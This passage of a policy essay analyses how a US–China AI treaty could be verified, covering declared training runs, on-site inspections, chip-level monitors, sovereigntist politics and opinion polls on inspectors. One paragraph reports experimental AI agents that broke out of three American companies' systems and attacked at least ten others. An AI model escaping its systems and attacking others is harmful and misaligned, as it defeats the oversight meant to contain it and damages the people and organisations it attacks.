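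Opponents at home can then use the uncertainty against the treaty. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, who shows that instruments can be used to estimate how much cheating might go unnoticed, but politicians decide how much is acceptable. An opponent can always describe one more way to cheat and demand a method to catch it. Daley expects some of these demands to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Helms's condition about detecting a single tonne of chemical agent fits that description. Meeting such a demand requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the original fear of spying.

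Daley has no AI treaty to test this argument on, and the early test ban talks are partly a counterexample, since better seismology let the United States ask for fewer inspections. But seismometers reveal little about a country beyond ground movement, while records of chip use could reveal much more, so the argument is stronger for AI than for most earlier weapons.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Engineers would design the monitoring to reveal whether the inspected country was complying and as little else as possible, and that country could check what information had left the building. Researchers have done something like this for six narrow tasks, but in August 2026 Daley still called it conjecture that the approach would work against a state.

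### A duty to declare, or a duty to ask?

Daley imagines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations, and an undeclared run above that size would be a violation. Neither country would have to stop developing AI. National law would require companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A small body run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with the register of chips and could ask for managed access if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

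Each country would gain warning of what the other was building. This appeals to governments that expect the race to continue and doubt that a short lead would last. A government that thought a lead could become permanent would have strong reason to hide its largest training runs. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both countries want this warning. The agreement would also have to detect a training run before it finished, because a company can copy a trained model and nobody can then recall the copies.

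Scher and colleagues would give outsiders much more authority. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a fairly small model, and an American inspector could do the same in China. The new international body could order a pause in a run, and its director could change the thresholds for 30 days without anyone's approval. The United States and China could amend the agreement by consensus, and the text does not mention a vote in any legislature. In 1997 the Senate required the president to bring it every amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

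Leaving would also be difficult. A country would give a year's notice and spend that year disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or handing them over. Other members could still use sabotage or military force against it if it then worked towards superintelligence. This is consistent with MIRI's belief that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. But Rabkin's test is that a government must be able to judge and repudiate its own treaties. An agreement that punishes departure this heavily fails that test, though a duty to declare large training runs could pass it.

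### A suspected run in Arizona

Suppose an agreement like Daley's is in force with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Chinese analysts suspect an undeclared run at a privately owned data centre in Arizona with 100,000 H100s, which would need about 12 days to finish. If the treaty borrowed the draft agreement's deadlines and Congress copied its chemical inspection rules, events might go like this:

1. The joint body finds that the company's records do not account for all its chips' time, and China asks the United States to explain. The government has five days.
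2. The explanation does not satisfy China, which requests an inspection. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would both have to approve it, so Washington could end the matter here.
3. Washington approves, and has 24 hours to provide access. The owner refuses to let anyone in.
4. The government asks a judge for a warrant. If the judge grants it, inspectors whom both countries have approved arrive with an FBI escort.
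5. Inside, they look for evidence of a training run. At least half of the 12 days have passed.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and argues that finding out which policies will not transfer is a useful result. The vetting of inspectors and the FBI escort transfer easily to AI inspections. An escort can keep inspectors out of rooms that are off limits, but cannot stop an expert from learning something at a glance in a room they are allowed to enter.

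The warrant rules for chemical inspections would work less well for data centres. A judge could approve a routine visit to a data centre chosen at random, much as for a chemical plant. Under the chemical rules, though, a visit based on suspicion would need a criminal warrant, and China might have to reveal a spy to show probable cause. High power use would prove little, because lawful work uses power too. A warrant for a single visit is even less suited to the continuous monitoring that the draft agreement demands. Scher and colleagues point out that resident inspectors already work in American nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses, but those inspectors are American officials in industries that the government has regulated closely for decades.

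The chemical and nuclear models of managed access fail for AI. Brazil could cover its centrifuges because inspectors could learn most of what they needed by measuring the uranium gas. In a data centre, the proof of what the chips did is in the code, data and finished model, which are the company's most valuable secrets. If the company covers these, inspectors can only count chips and look at cables. They could learn more by repeating part of the work on a computer that both sides trust. They would have to do this inside the building, because the draft forbids them to take data away.

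Finally, the president might refuse inspectors entry on national security grounds, as Congress allowed for chemical inspections. If the government itself conducted a secret training run, it would probably use a site that already did classified work. The right to refuse would then protect a site that China had reason to suspect, and China could claim the same right for its own military data centres.

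Scher and colleagues try to avoid exempting sensitive sites completely. These sites would get more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but the monitoring would still have to show that nobody was training a banned model. They concede that other countries might find the different treatment unfair. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and responding to unclear evidence in steps, from asking questions to temporarily shutting down the cluster. Refusals are useful evidence only if they are rare. Governments with many legitimate secrets would refuse often, and the other side would soon learn very little from a refusal.

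### Machines or visitors?

Monitoring by machine seems easier on sovereignty because no foreigners enter the site. It is easier for the town around a data centre, where residents would notice a sensor even less than Magna's residents noticed the Soviet inspectors.

A company worried about its constitutional rights may have more to fear from a monitor built into its chips than from a human inspector. An inspector comes for a few days, with a notice that limits what he or she may examine. A monitor works all the time, and a court might well treat it as a continuous search. An FBI agent can watch an inspector but cannot see what a chip is sending, so both countries would have to examine the design in advance and then make sure that the installed chips matched it. American law already lets a company sue the government over a leak by a chemical inspector, but a company that lost secrets through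 a faulty device might struggle to prove who had taken them.

The greatest difference is that a machine can also enforce the rules. The draft agreement would allow devices that let the United States and China, acting together, switch off chips if they could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention, without adopting it, a system in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. No weapons inspector has had such power over an American factory. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring tools that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A simpler safeguard would be to build devices that can only report and leave the response to governments.

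## Where do sovereignty-minded movements stand on an AI treaty now?

The best-known American sovereigntists who want AI restrained have asked the federal government to test the strongest models and approve them before release, and some want a ban on building superintelligence. Few have said whether they also want a treaty with China, and hardly any seem to have said whether they would let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Other nationalists, including much of the Trump administration, oppose strict limits even at home because they think the United States has to beat China.

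People can support domestic limits on AI without supporting a treaty, and those who favor a treaty in principle may still refuse its inspectors.

### The populists who want limits

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, now hosts the influential podcast *War Room*. In February 2017 he told a conservative conference that the new administration's first aim was national security and sovereignty, and that it also aimed to take apart the "administrative state". He wants federal officials to have more power over AI, because he expects it to destroy jobs on a huge scale and distrusts the companies that make it.

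In October 2025 Bannon signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the call. Glenn Beck, a radio host who had put his name to a 2012 novel about life under a tyrannical UN plan, also signed. Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the other signers. The call was a single sentence, and the signers did not specify who would impose the ban or how anyone would check compliance.

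*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) was longer, with 33 principles. According to Hardin (2026), who announced it for the institute, religious groups, conservative broadcasters, trade unions and progressive campaigners wrote it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Bannon and Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Most of the principles are about children, jobs, monopolies and companies' legal liability. One repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence. Another proposes "pre-development review and independent oversight" of highly autonomous systems, by reviewers with authority to prohibit them.

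None of the principles concerns treaties, China or foreign inspectors. The signers agreed on so much else that they could leave these out, and their views on them probably differ widely. Malo Bourgon signed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would let a Chinese official stop a training run in the United States. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 proposal, signed too. Bannon signed the same text, but that is not evidence that he would accept either plan.

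On 15 May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter with a narrower request. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous models, as quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, and they also wanted the United States to lead the world in AI. Humans First, a conservative group that had also endorsed the Declaration, organised the letter. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that around three dozen of the signers were church leaders. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level".

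The signers complained that "unelected elites", by which they meant the heads of American AI companies, experiment on the public without accountability. Bolton once made nearly the same complaint about global bodies. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the signers compared AI to aviation and nuclear materials, which the government controls strictly. They used the comparison to argue for federal approval, but a supporter of an AI treaty could point out that the United States has also opened its civil nuclear plants to international inspectors.

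The letter and the Declaration also differ on timing. Reviewers would examine the riskiest systems before anyone built them under the Declaration, while under the letter officials would examine a model only before the company deployed it. By then, the training that a compute treaty would limit is over, so someone who agrees with the letter accepts federal inspection but may or may not accept limits on training.

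### Is Humans First a sovereigntist group?

Humans First used to include people from both left and right. In March 2026 it held a meeting in New York where Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, represented Trump's supporters. One of the organisers was a veteran of the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of grassroots conservatives under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer explained that left and right worked too differently to share one group.

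Some of Trump's supporters suspect that rich donors are behind Humans First. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the group to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the group of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she arrived and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

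The group's origins are weak evidence of what the letter's signers believe, since Bannon had been warning about AI for more than a year. Those origins matter more for a future treaty campaign, because conservative critics have already called a purely domestic proposal a front for progressive philanthropists, and they would find it easier to say the same of a plan involving an international agency.

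In mid-October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform. Its main proposals include export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The United States can adopt both without another government's agreement, and American officials would enforce them.

Bannon is a China hawk as well as a sovereigntist. He attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, according to an opinion article in The Fulcrum. Export controls and a treaty are compatible in principle, because a government can use the same chip-tracking records for both. But China is unlikely to open its data centres to a country that refuses to sell it those chips, unless the treaty also settles that dispute.

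### The nationalists who want to win

The case for speed also rests on sovereignty, in the sense of national independence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded in 2021 by former officials of Trump's first administration, published its *America First AI Agenda* in November 2025. The agenda warns that a Chinese victory could leave Americans "completely dependent on the Chinese Communist Party" for AI that their economy and defence need. A country that dependent would lose much of its freedom to act, even if it remained legally sovereign.

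The institute does not want AI left unrestrained. It accuses Silicon Valley of bias against conservatives and of exposing children to pornography, and warns that in beating China "we cannot become China" through censorship and mass surveillance. Bannon could agree with all of that. The institute disagrees with the populists mainly about new federal powers. On 15 September 2026 Michael Faulkender, who leads its AI work, called for dealing with security risks "through existing authorities", according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI and Emerging Technology*. The institute already knew of the danger, because four days earlier it had published a report on experimental AI agents that broke out of three American companies' systems and attacked at least ten others.

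The institute's view of China also makes it hard to accept inspectors. An April 2026 brief, summarised in the America First Policy Institute's *American Innovation*, accuses Chinese developers of keeping up by stealing and sabotaging American work. Anyone who believes this would expect a Chinese inspector to be a spy, but would also have strong reasons to want American inspectors in China. The same conflict made the Reagan administration retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987.

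The administration went further in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Its domestic policy has changed more. In May 2026 most White House officials believed that light regulation would win the AI race, and even those who wanted the government to test models had backed away from giving it the power to approve them. By then several large companies had agreed to let officials examine new models before release.

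Conservative commentators do not all agree with the White House. In the Washington Examiner, *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to* (Laffin, 2026) argued that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have, and that the realistic course was to beat China and pray that any catastrophes were small. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article published earlier in the same newspaper, before Xi Jinping's September visit, instead urged Trump to use his gift for deals to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi. It appealed to Trump as a negotiator, which suits nationalists better than an appeal to global governance. Among the statements discussed here, it is the clearest call for an AI treaty in a conservative outlet, though one opinion article is weak evidence of a movement.

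### Trump at the UN and with Xi

On 23 September 2025, the same week that Kratsios rejected global control of AI, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The United States had opposed verification for that treaty since it rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

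Under this plan, AI would be used to check for germ weapons, and nobody would inspect AI companies. Trump did not explain what data the system would use, whether anyone would visit laboratories, or who would act on a finding. Fluegel urged other governments to worry less about these details and use the political opening. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, from The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological weapons, was much more sceptical. The sceptics have the stronger case on substance, because the main dispute in 2001 was about visits, which better data analysis would not settle.

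Some sovereigntists were alarmed anyway. The New American's *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* pointed out that Trump had denounced "destructive globalism" in the same speech. The John Birch Society, which has campaigned for decades to take the United States out of the UN, owns the magazine's publisher. The article is a rare recent example of sovereigntists objecting to verification as such, even when an American president they generally support proposes it and promises to run it. Trump seems to have seen no contradiction, perhaps because the United States would build and lead the system.

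Trump's talks with China have moved slowly towards AI. He met Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Neither government's official summary mentioned AI explicitly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning a formal dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the arrangements with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi came to Washington in September.

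On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments would also call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Bannon and the other signers of the Declaration use "superintelligence" for a far more powerful kind of AI, which they say nobody should build yet. A poll or treaty about "super intelligence" could now refer to AI in general or only to that more powerful kind.

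The White House announced no verification for the channel, and neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other. Each government chooses what to pass on, and the other has no right to check it. The channel is useful in a crisis, for example if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, as American agents had already attacked American companies. It does not help a government that suspects the other of a secret training run.

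| Date | Statement or agreement | What it would do | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump's proposal at the UN | Use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons | Not specified |
| October 2025 | Call that Bannon and Beck signed | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Not specified |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same ban, with review before companies build highly autonomous systems | Independent reviewers, nationality not specified |
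| May 2026 | Humans First letter | Make companies pass tests before deploying dangerous models | The US government |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Hold talks and pass on warnings | Nobody |
| October 2026 | Humans First platform | Restrict exports and visas, among other measures | American officials |

Only Trump's UN proposal involves international verification, and it does not apply to AI development.

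### What China has said

China's main statement, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty. It opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, a complaint about American export controls. It also supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN.

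Beijing is therefore friendlier than Washington to a global AI body. But the initiative has no provision for one country to inspect another's AI, and a country can join such a body without admitting anyone to its data centres. The United States rejects the institution and China welcomes it, but their positions on inspection are similar, since neither government has publicly offered to let the other check its large training runs.

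Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. They expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If that happened, a register of chips would become harder to keep, because fewer of China's chips would come from suppliers that other governments can track.

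Academics were more hopeful after the May summit. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had made the subject more practical. If the talks ever reached inspections, China might again insist that a country's own intelligence should not be enough to trigger one, as it did in earlier negotiations after American warships followed the Chinese ship *Yinhe* in 1993.

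### States and towns

In the United States, people who care about state power mostly favor stricter AI rules. In July 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a provision in a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it, and the Senate struck it out 99 to 1. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the provision, along with many state legislators and attorneys general.

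Trump then tried to do part of the same thing himself with a December 2025 executive order that threatened states over their AI laws, and Republican governors objected again. By May 2026 the White House was pressing Congress for a national framework to replace what it called a "patchwork of conflicting state laws".

In the 1950s, states'-rights supporters of the Bricker Amendment feared treaties because *Missouri v. Holland* let Congress use them to override the states. Today's governors might raise the same constitutional objection to an AI treaty if Congress used it to cancel stricter state rules. Most of them are defending their power to regulate AI companies, so they would have much less to object to if the treaty set minimum rules and let states go further.

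Towns have resisted AI more directly by opposing data centres. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American citizens between February and March 2026, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, including 31 percent who strongly opposed them, and 21 percent supported them. Residents worry about energy costs and the effect on their surroundings, much as ranchers in Utah and Nevada worried about the MX missile shelters.

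A pause treaty might please these residents because it would reduce the demand for data centres. They also have little reason to object to foreign inspectors entering a building they never wanted. But blocking a data centre in one county does not limit AI if the company builds it in the next, and a campaign about electricity bills may end if someone else agrees to pay the bills. So it would be a mistake to count these residents as supporters of an international limit on computing.

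### What the polls asked about limits at home

Large majorities of Americans support domestic limits on AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was safe, and 9 percent disagreed.

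That poll also asked people to choose between a future in which AI served people and companies answered for harm, or one in which AI moved fast and markets decided what worked. Seventy-three percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose the first. The institute campaigns for strict limits and wrote both descriptions, and the first sounds much more attractive, so the figures probably overstate how settled these opinions are.

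Support for stopping AI altogether depends heavily on the alternatives. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 percent to 17. Similarly, 57 percent supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. But voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Most people who support a pause therefore seem to want safe AI and would accept a milder way of getting it.

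This is a problem for the pause treaty that MIRI and others propose, because domestic voters would have to prefer it to ordinary regulation. It is less of a problem for a treaty that only requires governments to declare large training runs.

### What the polls asked about a treaty and its inspectors

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs survey respondents and shows them arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. In February 2026 it asked 2,509 adults whether the United States should work with other countries to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that 77 percent were in favour, including 78 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats. In May and June the program put the proposal to 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive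 congressional districts, and support among Republicans ranged from 63 to 85 percent. The published question does not mention inspection.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording of a February 2024 survey question about an AI treaty. Member countries would agree on rules to keep large AI systems secure and make sure humans could always shut them down. They would have to disclose information about their programmes and "agree to inspections", and an international agency would "monitor and inspect" their large AI projects to see whether they kept to the rules. Seventy-seven percent of respondents wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, including 71 percent of Republicans, 84 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of respondents in the most Republican districts.

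This seems to be the closest any published poll has come to asking about foreign inspectors for AI, and the result is almost the same as in 1946, when 75 percent of Americans supported inspectors searching for atomic bombs. It is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but less so than it appears, because respondents read about inspecting "nations'" projects and may not have pictured international officials inside a private American company. They were also not told whether the inspectors might be Chinese. The treaty they were asked about would have regulated large AI systems without a pause in development or a cap on computing power.

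The other survey that mentioned inspectors, conducted by the same researchers in the summer of 2025, described a treaty banning weapons that choose to fire without a human decision. Under it, governments would let a UN agency "inspect their weapons systems". The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent of 1,202 adults were in favour, including 75 percent of Republicans, 77 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents. The final question asked about prohibiting the weapons but didn't mention inspection again, so some people may have been answering only about the ban.

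Support had been 81 percent in 2024, but fell by eight points among Democrats and two among Republicans. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) notes that Republicans backed the treaty even though the government opposed such a ban. A Republican president campaigning against the treaty by name might well have changed their view.

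| What the question covered | Poll | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal power to block a risky AI system | Verasight, July 2026 | 80% | – |
| Government tests before companies use AI for important decisions about people | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 78% | 78% |
| A treaty to regulate large AI programmes | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 77% | 78% |
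| A similar treaty, with an agency to "monitor and inspect" | Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | 77% | 71% |
| A ban on autonomous weapons, with UN inspection | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 74% | 75% |

Republican support was seven points lower for the treaty with inspection, but inspection may not be the cause, because the two treaty surveys were two years apart and AI was far more prominent in 2026. Measuring the effect of inspection would require an experiment that gave half the respondents a version with inspectors and half a version without.

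### Whom would Americans trust to run it?

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey that asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. This is a more demanding role than inspection. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

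"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Yet 72 percent of the whole sample had rated American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share had rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. Many Americans evidently want their country to lead and do not see that as a reason to keep AI entirely in American hands.

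Sargent and colleagues also estimated how each attitude related to the choice of institution, holding the others constant. Someone who rated the importance of monitoring AI five points higher had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". People more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government, with about twice the odds for a five-point difference, but they were not measurably less likely to choose the multinational partnership.

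But respondents may have imagined a partnership of allies. Many who would trust Britain and Japan to help run an AI system might not trust China to do so, and a compute treaty without China would leave out the country Americans most want to check.

The strongest hint of how a sovereigntist campaign might fare is in the Maryland researchers' 2025 survey, though the relevant question was about domestic rules. The survey presented five arguments against making companies pass government tests before using AI for important decisions. The most convincing was that this would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power", which 69 percent of respondents, and 73 percent of Republicans, found at least somewhat convincing. After also hearing the arguments in favour, 84 percent of Republicans supported the tests. The survey's two arguments against the autonomous weapons treaty were about military advantage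 and existing law. No pollster seems to have tested an argument about the power of foreign inspectors.
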